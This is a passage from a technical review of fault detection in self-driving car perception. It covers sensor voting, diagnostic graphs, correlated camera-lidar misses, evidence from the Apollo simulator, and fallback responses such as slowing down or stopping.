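A third sensor provides better evidence. If the radar also reports the pedestrian, the lidar and radar outvote the camera two to one. The lidar–camera and camera–radar comparisons fail, while the lidar–radar comparison passes. The vote is right as long as no more than one sensor is wrong. If each sensor independently missed a pedestrian one time in ten (an invented figure), at least two of the three would miss the same pedestrian only 2.8% of the time.

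The vote gives the wrong answer when two sensors make the same mistake. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, they outvote the radar, and the machine discards the only correct report.

Tolerances cause a different problem. Suppose the lidar places a pedestrian at 20.0 metres, the radar at 20.8 and the camera at 21.6, and the tolerance is 1 metre. The radar agrees with both the lidar and the camera, but the lidar and camera disagree with each other. Each of those two still agrees with one other sensor, so a majority vote cannot identify which is wrong.

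Sensors also can't all vote on every question. Radar can help detect an object, but its resolution is too coarse to reliably distinguish a pedestrian from a post. That often leaves only two sensors to classify the object, with no third to break the tie if they disagree.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested voting with camera-based detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared three rules, which kept an object if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or only if all did. None of these rules can correct an error that every detector makes. They scored the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false detections. Under the "at least half" rule, three different networks together scored 0.560, below the 0.588 that the best of them scored alone. Adding a fourth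 network raised the combined score to 0.609, and adding a fifth lowered it to 0.559.

The voting rule may explain part of this pattern. With three or four networks, an object needs two votes to be kept, so the fourth network only added chances to reach two. Adding the fifth raised the requirement to three.

### Diagnostic graphs

A three-way vote cannot represent all the ways a perception system can fail. A detector may miss a car, misplace it or classify it as a truck, and the fusion step may pair the wrong detections. Antonante and colleagues organise these possible failures in a diagnostic graph.

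The graph includes failure modes, which are specific ways a component or its output can be wrong. Each is either active or inactive at a given moment. The graph also includes diagnostic tests, which either pass or fail. Each test checks a set of failure modes, called its scope. For example, a test that compares the lidar's and the camera's object lists checks for failures of both lists, while a familiarity test on the camera's network checks only for that network's failure. The graph connects each test to the failure modes in its scope. It can also contain rules that engineers know beforehand, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

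When the tests run, they produce a vector of results, which Antonante and colleagues call the syndrome, as a doctor might call a set of symptoms. The monitor then has to reason backwards from the results to the faults. The simplest method looks for the smallest set of faults that could have produced all the results. If $f_i$ is 1 when failure mode $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $z$ is the vector of results, the task is

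$$\min_f \sum_i f_i \quad \text{such that } f \text{ could have produced } z.$$

For the three sensors at the crossing, a fault in the camera's output is the only single fault that explains both failed comparisons, so the method identifies the camera as faulty, just as a majority vote would. Unlike a vote, the method also works when tests have different scopes or when some pairs of sensors have no test. The search can take a very long time for large systems, but a perception system typically has tens to hundreds of failure modes, which standard optimisation software can handle.

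The idea is much older than self-driving cars. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes Ray Reiter's logical formalisation, in which engineers model only how a system behaves when it works. A diagnosis is then a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the contradiction between the model and the observations. A set is minimal if no component can be dropped from it, so a contradiction can have several diagnoses of different sizes. At the crossing, one diagnosis is that the camera is wrong, and another is that the lidar and the radar are both wrong but happen to agree. Choosing the smaller set assumes that faults are rare and independent of each other.

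### What a passed or failed test proves

Which faults could have produced a result depends on how reliable the test is. Antonante and colleagues define four models.

An OR test fails exactly when at least one failure mode in its scope is active. A Weak-OR test passes when none is active and fails when some but not all are active. If all are active, it may pass or fail, because two detectors that make the same mistake agree. (The study's printed formula swaps "pass" and "fail" in the first two cases, but its text makes the intended meaning clear.) A Weaker-OR test passes when no failure mode is active and may pass or fail otherwise. A Noisy-OR test has a probability for each outcome.

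The table applies these definitions to a comparison of two outputs with one failure mode each. The Noisy-OR column is for a test that detects each active failure with probability 0.9 and raises a false alarm about each inactive one with probability 0.01.

| Active failure modes | OR | Weak-OR | Weaker-OR | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | pass | pass | pass | fails 2% of the time |
| One | fail | fail | pass or fail | fails 90% of the time |
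| Both | fail | pass or fail | pass or fail | fails 99% of the time |

Real comparisons don't quite fit any of the first three models. In the study's experiment, an object counts as misplaced if its position is off by more than 2.5 metres, and the test fails if the two sensors' positions for it differ by more than 2.5 metres. If the camera places a car 3 metres too far away and the lidar places it 1 metre too far, the difference is only 2 metres. The test passes although the camera's output is faulty, which neither an OR test nor a Weak-OR test would allow. If instead the camera places the car 1.5 metres too far and the lidar 1.5 metres too near, both outputs are acceptable but the test fails, a false alarm that even the Weaker-OR model rules out.

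The Noisy-OR model allows both kinds of mistake. If $d_i$ is the probability that the test detects failure mode $i$ and $a_i$ is the probability of a false alarm about it, then

$$P(\text{pass} \mid f) = \prod_{i \in \text{scope}} (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i}.$$

The monitor multiplies these probabilities across all the tests, weights the result by how common each fault is, and picks the most probable combination of faults. Antonante and colleagues do this with a factor graph, a network of small probability tables, and learn the probabilities from runs where they know the true faults.

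### Blaming the camera, in numbers

At the crossing, the lidar–camera and camera–radar tests fail and the lidar–radar test passes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sensor's output is faulty 5% of the time, independently of the others, and that the tests have the same error rates as in the table.

If only the camera is faulty, each failed test had one active fault in its scope. Its probability of failing was $1 - 0.1 \times 0.99 = 0.901$. The lidar–radar test had no active fault in its scope and passed with probability $0.99^2 = 0.9801$. If the lidar and the radar are both faulty instead, the two failed tests are just as likely as before, but the lidar–radar test must have missed two faults at once, with probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The ratio of the two explanations is

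$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.901^2 \times 0.9801}{0.05^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.901^2 \times 0.01} \approx 1900.$$

A fault in the camera alone is therefore about 1,900 times as likely as faults in just the lidar and radar. It is about 108 times as likely as the next most likely explanation, that no sensor is faulty and both failed tests were false alarms. Across all eight combinations of faults, the probability that only the camera is faulty is 97.5%.

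Most of that confidence comes from the 0.01 probability that the lidar–radar test passes when both sensors are faulty. The Noisy-OR model assumes that the test has a separate chance of catching each fault, so two faults are harder to miss than one. But if the lidar and the radar overlook the same pedestrian, their lists match and the test passes. If they make the same error half the time when both are faulty, the test's probability of passing rises to about 0.5, and the odds fall to about 37 to 1. If they also tend to fail together, so that both are faulty 1% of the time instead of 0.25%, the odds fall to about 9 to 1.

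The monitor blames the camera in all three versions, but the machine should not respond the same way each time. Ignoring the camera is reasonable at odds of 1,900 to 1, but at 9 to 1 it would be wrong too often for a decision about a pedestrian. Fitting the Noisy-OR numbers to better data would not solve this, because the formula has no term for errors that sensors share. Engineers could include shared errors by using a different probability table, which the diagnostic graph allows, but they would have to know how common those errors are.

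### How many faults a system can identify

Before building a monitor, engineers can ask how many simultaneous faults it could identify in the worst case, a number they call diagnosability. A system is $\kappa$-diagnosable if, whenever at most $\kappa$ failure modes are active, the test results determine exactly which ones. Equivalently, no two different sets of up to $\kappa$ active failure modes can produce the same results.

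The idea comes from a 1967 paper by Preparata, Metze and Chien about processors that test each other. In their model, a healthy processor judges others correctly, while a faulty one may give any verdict. According to the 2020 paper by Antonante and colleagues, identifying $t$ faulty processors takes at least $2t+1$ processors, each tested by at least $t$ others. A monitor therefore needs at least three sensors to guarantee that it can identify a single faulty one.

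Adding units doesn't increase the number of faults a system can diagnose unless more units test each one. Suppose five processors form a ring and each tests only the next. Five units could in principle allow two faults, but the limit here is one because only one processor tests each unit. If processors 1 and 3 are faulty, processor 5 correctly reports that 1 is faulty, and processor 2 correctly reports that 3 is faulty. The results can be identical if processors 1 and 2 are faulty, because a faulty processor 2 may wrongly report that 3 is faulty.

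### The Apollo experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested diagnostic graphs in a driving simulator on version 7 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. They monitored four modules: the lidar, camera and radar detectors, and the fusion step. Each module's output had three failure modes, which were a missed or invented object, an object more than 2.5 metres out of position, and an object of the wrong class. Each module also had one failure mode of its own, which brought the total to 16.

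The monitor ran 18 tests, one for each of the three kinds of error on each of the six pairs of outputs. The tests were simple and covered only the area that both sensors observed. The test for missed objects compared the number of objects in the two lists. If a list omitted a real pedestrian and included a nonexistent one elsewhere, the count would not change, and only the position test could detect the errors.

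If the 18 comparisons behaved as OR tests, the system would be 5-diagnosable, and with Weak-OR tests it would be 3-diagnosable. These limits apply to the number of failure modes, and each bad module involves at least two, because a faulty output always comes with a faulty module. A limit of three therefore covers only one bad module, and a limit of five covers two.

The Weak-OR limit comes from a tie. Suppose the lidar and camera detectors both miss a pedestrian whom the radar and the fusion step report. Every comparison between the two pairs fails, while the comparisons within each pair can pass. The same results would appear if the radar and the fusion step had both reported a pedestrian who wasn't there. The fusion step also computes its list from the other three sources, so that list is not an independent fourth source.

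With Weaker-OR tests, the diagnosability is 0. The monitor may still identify faults, but the theory can't guarantee a correct answer even when there is only one. A Weaker-OR test may pass no matter what is wrong, so a fault could leave all 18 tests passing, as if the system were healthy. The smallest-set search in the experiment assumed Weaker-OR tests, so its answers weren't guaranteed to be correct.

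The researchers simulated ten kinds of difficult scene, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, collected 1,650 snapshots, and used 165 of them to compare the methods, including two simple baselines. When a comparison failed, the first baseline flagged both outputs as wrong, and the second flagged only the less trusted one, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera.

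| Method | Wrong verdicts about outputs, out of 1,980 | Identification accuracy, outputs and modules | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults (factor graph) | 65 | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Blame the less trusted output | 106 | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 125 | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame both outputs | 216 | 84.8% | 89.1% |

The numbers of wrong verdicts can be calculated from the published percentages, since 165 snapshots with 12 output failure modes each give 1,980 verdicts. The factor graph correctly identified 93.3% of all failure modes and 96.7% of the output failure modes. The study's text mislabels the second figure as the overall accuracy. With 16 failure modes per snapshot, 93.3% accuracy averages about one wrong verdict per snapshot.

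Accuracy also makes every method here look better than it is, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. The test snapshots contained 146 output faults. The factor graph found 98 of them (67% recall) and reported 17 that did not exist (85% precision). A monitor that always reported no faults would miss all 146 but still be 92.6% accurate on outputs, which is better than the method that marks both outputs as faulty and not far below the smallest-set search.

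The simple methods detected faults better than the factor graph. They raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, and they were right in 89.1% of snapshots. The factor graph scored 76.7%, and Antonante and colleagues explain that it may dismiss a failed test as a false alarm. But 76.7% is the average of its scores for outputs (88.5%) and modules (64.8%), and its output score is only one snapshot out of 165 below that of the simple methods. In the study's labels, a module was faulty exactly when its output was, so almost the whole gap between the methods comes from cases where the factor graph's verdicts about modules contradicted its verdicts about outputs.

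A sensible design would therefore let any failed test raise the alarm and use the factor graph only to find the cause. The factor graph is fast enough for this, taking 0.79 milliseconds per snapshot on a desktop computer. Combining two successive snapshots raised its identification accuracy only slightly, to 93.6%. The study also derives a statistical bound on the average number of mistakes. All of these figures come from simulated scenes built to provoke failures. The test data also probably resembled the training data closely, because snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart are often nearly identical.

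### The deer

One further scene, in which a deer crossed a straight road in front of the car, was not part of the training data. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so their comparison failed, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as having missed an object. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second (about 30 kilometres per hour) and needed 1.4 seconds to stop, but it hit the deer because nothing in the experiment acted on the alarm. In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

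But the alarm stopped as the car got closer, when the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera detectors both missed the deer, so their lists agreed and the monitor reported no fault for a few metres. The alarm returned when the deer was in the radar's view again. A car that ended its fallback as soon as the alarm stopped might have sped up towards the deer.

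The gap also shows that diagnosability varies around a car. The figures of 5 and 3 hold only where all the sensors can see the object. An area covered by only the camera and the lidar allows just one comparison between sensors, which can't identify which of them is wrong or detect when both are. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding memory to the test, so that the monitor still accounts for an object after it leaves one sensor's view.

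### Work since 2025

In *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, the most direct response to diagnostic graphs, Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) question the need for so many sensors because redundant ones are expensive. They simulated a spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with a single camera. Their monitor calculates six measures of how well perception is working, such as the number of landmarks the camera recognises and the image's sharpness. It predicts the values of these measures under each of three faults: a scene that moves too fast, a damaged lens, and a view with too little light or detail. It then compares the predictions with the actual values and adjusts the probability of each fault.

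If two faults would look alike, the spacecraft can turn to a position where they would look different. This wasn't necessary for severe faults, which every method, including one with fixed thresholds, identified within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only the version that chose its own movements succeeded in all three cases, while random movements did worse. A car has less freedom to move, but it might slow down or shift within its lane to get a different view of an uncertain object. The method assumes only one fault at a time, so it can't represent the lidar and the radar both being wrong.

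Another approach is to diagnose the whole machine. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes each component by a contract, which lists what the component must guarantee. In one example, a vehicle has a perception component, a planner and a tracker that carries out the plan, and combining their contracts gives 212 guarantees for the whole vehicle. An observer outside the system can't see the signals between the components, so the diagnosis starts from the guarantees that the vehicle violates. This approach suits planners and controllers better than trained detectors, because engineers can write down how a planner or controller should behave.

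Two papers on conflicting image classifiers reverse the smallest-set search. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models in Novel Environments* (2025) looks for the largest set of predictions that a system can accept without contradiction. As with the smallest set of faults, the idea is to suspect as few errors as possible, here because the networks are presumably well trained. Its successor, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026), decides separately for each network and each class whether to trust the output. A system could then trust one network about trucks but not about pedestrians, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that the better sensor depends on the object. But the only contradiction that counts is two different classes for the same object, so there is no conflict to resolve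 when one network labels a pedestrian and another detects no one.

All methods that learn probabilities need recordings with known faults, and these are scarce. Possenti and colleagues note that public collections of difficult driving data mostly cover bad weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. Their toolkit adds artificial faults to existing recordings. It has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar, each with four severity levels. It labels every affected frame with the fault type and the part of the sensor involved.

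Engineers could use the toolkit to measure how often each comparison reacts to each sensor fault, which would replace the invented 0.9 in the crossing example with a measured value. But the labels describe damage to the sensor data, not mistakes in perception. A detector may still find every pedestrian in a slightly blurred image. It may also miss one in an undamaged image, where the toolkit would record no fault. To get the probabilities for a diagnostic graph, engineers would still have to run the detectors on the altered recordings and compare their outputs with the objects' true positions.

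## When do agreement and disagreement between sensors mislead?

Agreement between two sensors is good evidence only if they rarely make the same mistake at the same time, and disagreement is a good sign of a fault only if working sensors rarely disagree. Neither condition is safe to assume. In the crossing example, allowing the lidar and the radar to share errors cut the odds against the camera from about 1,900 to 1 to about 9 to 1. The rates of shared error in that example were invented, but recent recordings provide real ones.

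### Causes that affect both sensors

Dense fog is the clearest example of a condition that can make a camera and a lidar fail together. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) added physically modelled fog to simulated drives, with visibility of about 165, 100 or 50 metres. In the densest fog, only 1.3% of a lidar's light would survive the trip to an object 36 metres away and back, and the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from farther away. The mean average precision of a camera detector trained on clear images fell by 19% in the lightest fog and by 61% in the densest, from 0.692 to 0.272. Both sensors can therefore miss a car 45 metres ahead, and a check that compares their object lists would find no disagreement.

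*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that bad weather does less harm than this suggests. In bad weather a camera misses objects, while a lidar reports ghosts because particles in the air reflect its light, so the two sensors' mistakes should stay roughly independent if engineers count misses and ghosts separately. In dense fog, the simulated lidar did produce false points close to the car, but it also missed everything at a distance. The argument therefore fails for missed objects, which are the more dangerous mistake here.

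Most of the camera detector's drop in score came from its training. Detectors that Panwar and colleagues trained on equally foggy images scored 0.647 in the densest fog, so the images still contained enough information to find most of the cars. The first detector had never learned to use it. Two detectors trained on the same fair-weather recordings would both have this weakness, even if their sensors worked on different physical principles.

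Shared labels can do the same. In *FogDrive*, a vehicle gets a label only if at least five simulated lidar points hit it, and software projects that label into the camera images. A distant car that the camera can see but only four points hit has no label, so a camera network trained on this data learns to treat it as background. The labels cover at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 metres, so the effect is small at close range. But a test on the same labels would not reveal the effect, because an unlabelled car doesn't count as missed. An object that neither network learned to recognise is also absent from both lists, like the deer that Apollo's lidar and camera detectors both overlooked.

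Other shared causes have nothing to do with perception. If two sensors share a clock that is off by 100 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour misplaces everything by the same 1.4 metres in both lists, and the difference between them stays at zero. Engineers often calibrate a camera against the lidar. If the lidar is turned by one degree, the camera's calibration takes on the same error, and both sensors place a pedestrian 40 metres away about 70 centimetres to one side. A failed power supply can stop both sensors at once, and the monitor will treat two empty lists as agreement unless it also checks that data are arriving. Possenti and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks on time stamps and frame order to catch software faults, and comparisons between sensors to catch calibration faults. Those comparisons work as long as the two calibrations don't share the error.

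Even glare, usually cited as a camera-only problem, can also affect lidar if the light is strong enough to saturate its detectors. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected sensor faults into Baidu's Apollo. When the camera and lidar lost different parts of the scene, Apollo could often use data from one to fill the gaps in the other. Safety violations became much more frequent when strong light hid the same part from both.

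### What a small correlation does

The effect of shared causes on the number of joint misses is easy to underestimate. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian with probability $p$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors miss exactly the same pedestrians. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. A correlation of 0.1 between the misses raises this to about 11 times in 10,000. The second detector then finds only 89% of the pedestrians that the first one misses, instead of 99%.

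Improving the detectors does not solve this. If both miss rates drop to 1 in 1,000 and the correlation stays at 0.1, joint misses become about 11 times rarer, compared with 100 times rarer if misses were independent. Joint misses are then about 101 times as frequent as they would be under independence.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, conclude from the same formula that two detectors bring most of the hoped-for benefit only if the correlation is about as small as the miss rate. They add that proving such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

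### How often a camera and a lidar miss the same object

Cao and colleagues published the counts needed to estimate this correlation for real sensors. They used StreamPETR as the camera-only detector and TransFusion-L as the lidar-only detector. Their data include about 400,000 objects: 187,544 from nuScenes, about 191,000 from Waymo's open dataset and about 19,000 from KITTI, an older dataset recorded from a car with only forward-facing cameras. The table uses the nuScenes figures. Its last column and the rate expected under independence are calculated from the published percentages.

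| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% | 0.40 |

Distance affects both sensors, which explains part of the overall correlation of 0.40, but some correlation remains within every distance band. Objects hidden behind something else probably account for much of what remains, because a camera and a lidar on the same car have nearly the same viewpoint. The strict rule about position and the shared training data may also contribute.

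The correlation is lowest close to the car, which makes the near range look better than it is. Joint misses there are 1.8 times as frequent as they would be if the detectors missed objects independently, the largest factor at any range. Beyond 50 metres the factor is only 1.2, because each detector already misses most objects and the joint rate has little room to rise. If future detectors each missed only 1% of nearby objects but the correlation stayed at 0.16, joint misses would be about 17 times as frequent as under independence.

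The share of the camera's misses that the lidar would expose is a more useful number for a monitor. The lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector had missed within 10 metres, and 42% over all distances. This is strong evidence that a second kind of sensor is worth comparing against, but also that agreement between the two doesn't prove they have detected everything.

### Disagreement without a fault

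The same recordings contain a lot of disagreement that has nothing to do with broken sensors. A traffic cone is narrow, so at 25 metres few lidar beams may hit it, while it still covers enough pixels for a camera detector. A lidar that returns three points from such a cone is working as designed. The first two columns of this table give shares of all labelled objects, and the third is calculated from them and the share that both detectors found.

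| Object | Found by camera only | Found by lidar only | Camera detections with no lidar match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 16.8% | 14.3% | 36% |
| Bicycle | 14.2% | 18.5% | 40% |
| Pedestrian | 13.7% | 20.8% | 33% |
| Car | 5.3% | 19.6% | 9% |
| Truck | 2.9% | 24.2% | 6% |

Disagreement between the camera and lidar also varied with distance and direction. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, at 11.3%, although many fusion designs favour lidar at short range. Lidar-only detections peaked between 30 and 50 metres, at 26.9%. The lidar detector found a larger share of objects than the camera detector, by 20 percentage points behind the car and 7 in front.

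An object that is both far away and hit by few lidar points is harder to detect than expected from adding the two effects, so a correction for distance alone would be wrong for many objects.

The exact percentages depend on the detectors, but the ranking of object types is more stable. Pedestrians were more than twice as likely as cars to be camera-only with each of three camera detectors of very different quality, and also in the KITTI and Waymo recordings. But Cao and colleagues could test the detailed pattern by distance only on nuScenes, and their analysis leaves out weather, lighting and invented objects.

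A single fixed tolerance does not suit every kind of object. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a camera object has no lidar match for half a second. If unmatched detections lasted that long and occurred at the average rate, a row of ten detected cones at a roadworks would set off three or four alarms. Engineers could lengthen the delay or widen the permitted difference until the cones stopped setting off alarms, but the same setting would then apply to trucks. A real truck detected by the camera almost always has a lidar match, so an unmatched truck is much stronger evidence of a fault or a false detection, and the relaxed monitor would not raise an alarm for it.

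### When someone causes the disagreement

A person can also disturb a sensor on purpose. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* measured how five fusion networks performed when either the camera images or the radar data from recorded drives were disturbed. Performance dropped sharply when the images were disturbed but changed little when the radar data were. The networks depended mostly on the camera and often filtered out radar readings that contradicted it.

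A filter that keeps only the radar readings that fit the camera's can mislead a monitor. If the monitor takes its radar data from after the filter, the two sensors will agree too often, because the readings that disagreed have already been removed. The monitor has to use the radar data from before the filter.

Disagreement showed that sensing was abnormal but often did not show which sensor was disturbed. The study therefore suggests predicting the current scene from the last few frames and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. This might work for a sudden disturbance, but a slow one would gradually distort the frames used for the prediction. Nobody has yet tested the idea in these networks.

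The experiments disturbed only one sensor at a time. The rate of joint misses in ordinary driving can't predict the rate when someone is trying to affect both sensors, because the misses then no longer happen by chance.

### Adding a different physical principle

Radar is the obvious addition for bad weather. *RADE-Net* (2026) describes a radar-only detector that outperformed lidar and camera–lidar detectors in almost every category of bad weather, though not in normal conditions. However, the radar detectors also did better in bad weather than in good, which *RADE-Net* attributes to differences in where the labelled objects were, so results from different weather conditions are not directly comparable.

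Simulations offer weaker support than they appear to. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites measurements showing that fog and rain have a negligible effect on radar, so its simulation leaves the radar undisturbed. Panwar and colleagues also left the radar undisturbed. Neither simulation can confirm that fog and rain barely affect radar, because both assume it.

In the simulated fog, adding even a perfect radar to a camera–lidar detector raised mean average precision by only about 0.01, and by no more in dense fog than in light. The radar pointed forwards and covered less than half of the labelled objects, which partly explains the small gain. The average score doesn't show how often the radar detected a car that the other two sensors had missed, which matters more for a monitor.

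Recordings from real snow and rain show why no sensor can serve as a permanent reference. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, found that severe weather thinned both lidar and radar returns, sometimes leaving only a few points on an object. A camera can help then, unless snow or water covers its lens. In their tests, simply adding a camera to existing lidar–radar detectors improved accuracy in normal weather, but in bad weather accuracy rose little or fell.

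The case for comparing different sensors is stronger when only one has a fault. In Apollo, turning the camera slightly out of position caused fewer than one safety violation on average in a run of 100 simulated scenes, while turning the lidar caused 95. Tian and colleagues explain that fusion depends on the lidar for distances, so the intact camera could not correct errors in those distances. A consistency monitor could have raised an alarm about the misalignment, but the experiment did not include one. More than 60% of the violations found in simulation also occurred when the researchers repeated the tests with a real vehicle.

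*TRIM* (2026), which monitors a lidar detector from inside the detector's own network, notes that adding sensors only for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production vehicles.

### Training the networks separately

A cheaper option is to keep the same sensors and make the networks differ more from each other. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks in a pair learned from the same data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs. Training them on separate data lowered it to 0.58 and 0.66. Using different architectures or starting weights had almost no effect.

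Even the gain from separate data is doubtful, because the networks in those pairs were also less accurate. With the published accuracies, the formula for joint errors puts the share of letters that both networks got wrong at about 6.5%, with or without separate data. For photographs, the share rises from about 22% without separate data to about 26% with it. The drop in accuracy is hard to explain, because the study says that every network had the same amount of training data. Training two networks to make different mistakes could remove the correlation, but it also made each network less accurate.

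In a further experiment, the networks classified three-dimensional digits from up to five directions, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. Using different views reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more efficiently than the other methods, but the errors were still far from independent.

A monitor that compares classes would do somewhat better than these results suggest, because two sensors can misclassify the same object in different ways, which raises an alarm. It has no such advantage when both sensors miss a pedestrian, because both then report nothing.

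Shared errors also occur outside perception. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five language models worked on 500 calculation problems, and the correlations between their patterns of success and failure ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65. Separate development reduces shared errors, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

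### Checks without a trained network

A check that involves no training cannot have blind spots caused by gaps in training data. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) established strict bounds on what an existing classical lidar algorithm can detect, and supported their analysis with real sensor data. Engineers can use these bounds to work out what kind of lidar would reliably meet a given safety standard. Bansal and colleagues write that nobody had achieved such an analysis for neural-network perception.

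The algorithm can detect an object without recognising it, so it is well suited to detecting objects unknown to both networks, such as a deer. But it depends on the same lidar as the trained detector, so both miss the object when fog absorbs the laser light. This check can therefore complement a camera or radar but can't replace it. The results also cover only the algorithm's own performance, and its benefit inside a consistency monitor has not yet been measured.

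### Looking from somewhere else

All the sensors on a car can miss the same object when an obstacle blocks their view, but sensors at the roadside or on other vehicles may still detect it. *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring* (Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining the object lists that nearby vehicles and roadside units send by radio into a common model of the scene. Pedestrians and cyclists with a connected device could add their own positions. A monitor could then check each vehicle's perception against this model to find objects the vehicle missed or falsely detected.

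The proposal is a concept, with a plan for testing it in simulation. It leaves open whether the monitor should run in the vehicle, where it has more data, or at the roadside, where it is more independent but may respond too slowly. As described, the common model also includes the report of the vehicle under test, so a mistake in that report could affect the model it is checked against. Excluding the report from the vehicle's own check would be safer. The vehicles and roadside units would still need accurate positions and a common time, so the problem of shared clocks and positioning errors remains.

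### Tolerances that depend on context

The most direct remedy for disagreement without a fault is to set the tolerance according to the object and its position. Cao and colleagues built a similar tool for fusion, a map that uses distance, direction and the local density of lidar points to estimate how reliably the camera and the lidar detect objects at each place around the car. Engineers can inspect the map before deployment.

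Adding the map to four existing fusion detectors raised their mean average precision by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. One detector gained 1.1 points with the map and 0.3 with the same extra training but no map. A random map made the detector slightly worse, so the improvement depended on the information in the map. Park and colleagues adapted to context in finer detail by estimating where snow or rain had spoiled the camera image. Their method improved the accuracy of lidar–radar detectors by up to 6.5 percentage points measured from above and up to 7.4 in three dimensions.

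Both benefits were measured for fusion, but a monitor could use the same information. It could ignore a distant cone without a lidar match but react quickly to a nearby truck without one. But a tolerance based on past performance is loosest where the sensors perform worst. Behind the car, where the camera detector misses more, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real errors. It should therefore mark such areas as unchecked, so that a lack of alarms there doesn't count as agreement.

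## What should a machine do when its sensors disagree?

In the Apollo experiment, the alarm came in time, but the car still hit the deer because nothing acted on the alarm. An alarm protects people only if the machine has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the first condition as a formal assumption. The machine must start in a set of states where it always has at least one safe action that keeps it in the set. A car can leave the set by driving too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover.

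### From ignoring a sensor to stopping

The mildest response is to exclude the suspect sensor and carry on with the others. Passengers notice nothing, but the monitor must first identify which sensor is wrong. Excluding a sensor also reduces redundancy. A car that drops one of three sensors can still detect a disagreement between the remaining two, but it can no longer resolve it by vote.

A car can slow down without working out which sensor is wrong, and at half the speed it needs only a quarter of the braking distance. Yang and Wang combine slowing down with a longer following distance and a request that the driver take over, though the request can't work in a car without a driver.

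A machine can also switch to a simpler perception path, such as a program that finds obstacles in the lidar points without a neural network. This path gives it less information about its surroundings, so it has to drive more cautiously. Switching helps if the fault is in a trained network, but not if it is in the lidar.

If the machine can't safely continue its journey, it can perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as moving onto the hard shoulder and stopping. But changing lanes requires several seconds of reliable perception, and the machine is stopping because its perception is in doubt. Stopping immediately in its lane requires the least perception, although it also disrupts the journey most.

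Stopping is not always the safest choice. Aslam and colleagues noted in 2024 that a car travelling fast on a motorway may have no safe state within immediate reach, and Yang and Wang warn that a false alarm could create a new hazard by making a car brake suddenly on a clear road. A 2022 amendment to the UN regulation on automated lane keeping raised the maximum speed for such systems to 130 kilometres per hour (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). From that speed, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared takes six seconds and 109 metres to stop. Suppose the driver behind is 36 metres back (one second at that speed), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. That driver covers 54 metres before braking and runs into the car.

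A vehicle can complete a manoeuvre as planned and still stop somewhere unsafe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a comment from SAE International on draft UN rules for automated driving. The draft does not require a report when a vehicle reaches its "mitigated risk condition" but stops in an unsafe location, and it does not define "unsafe location".

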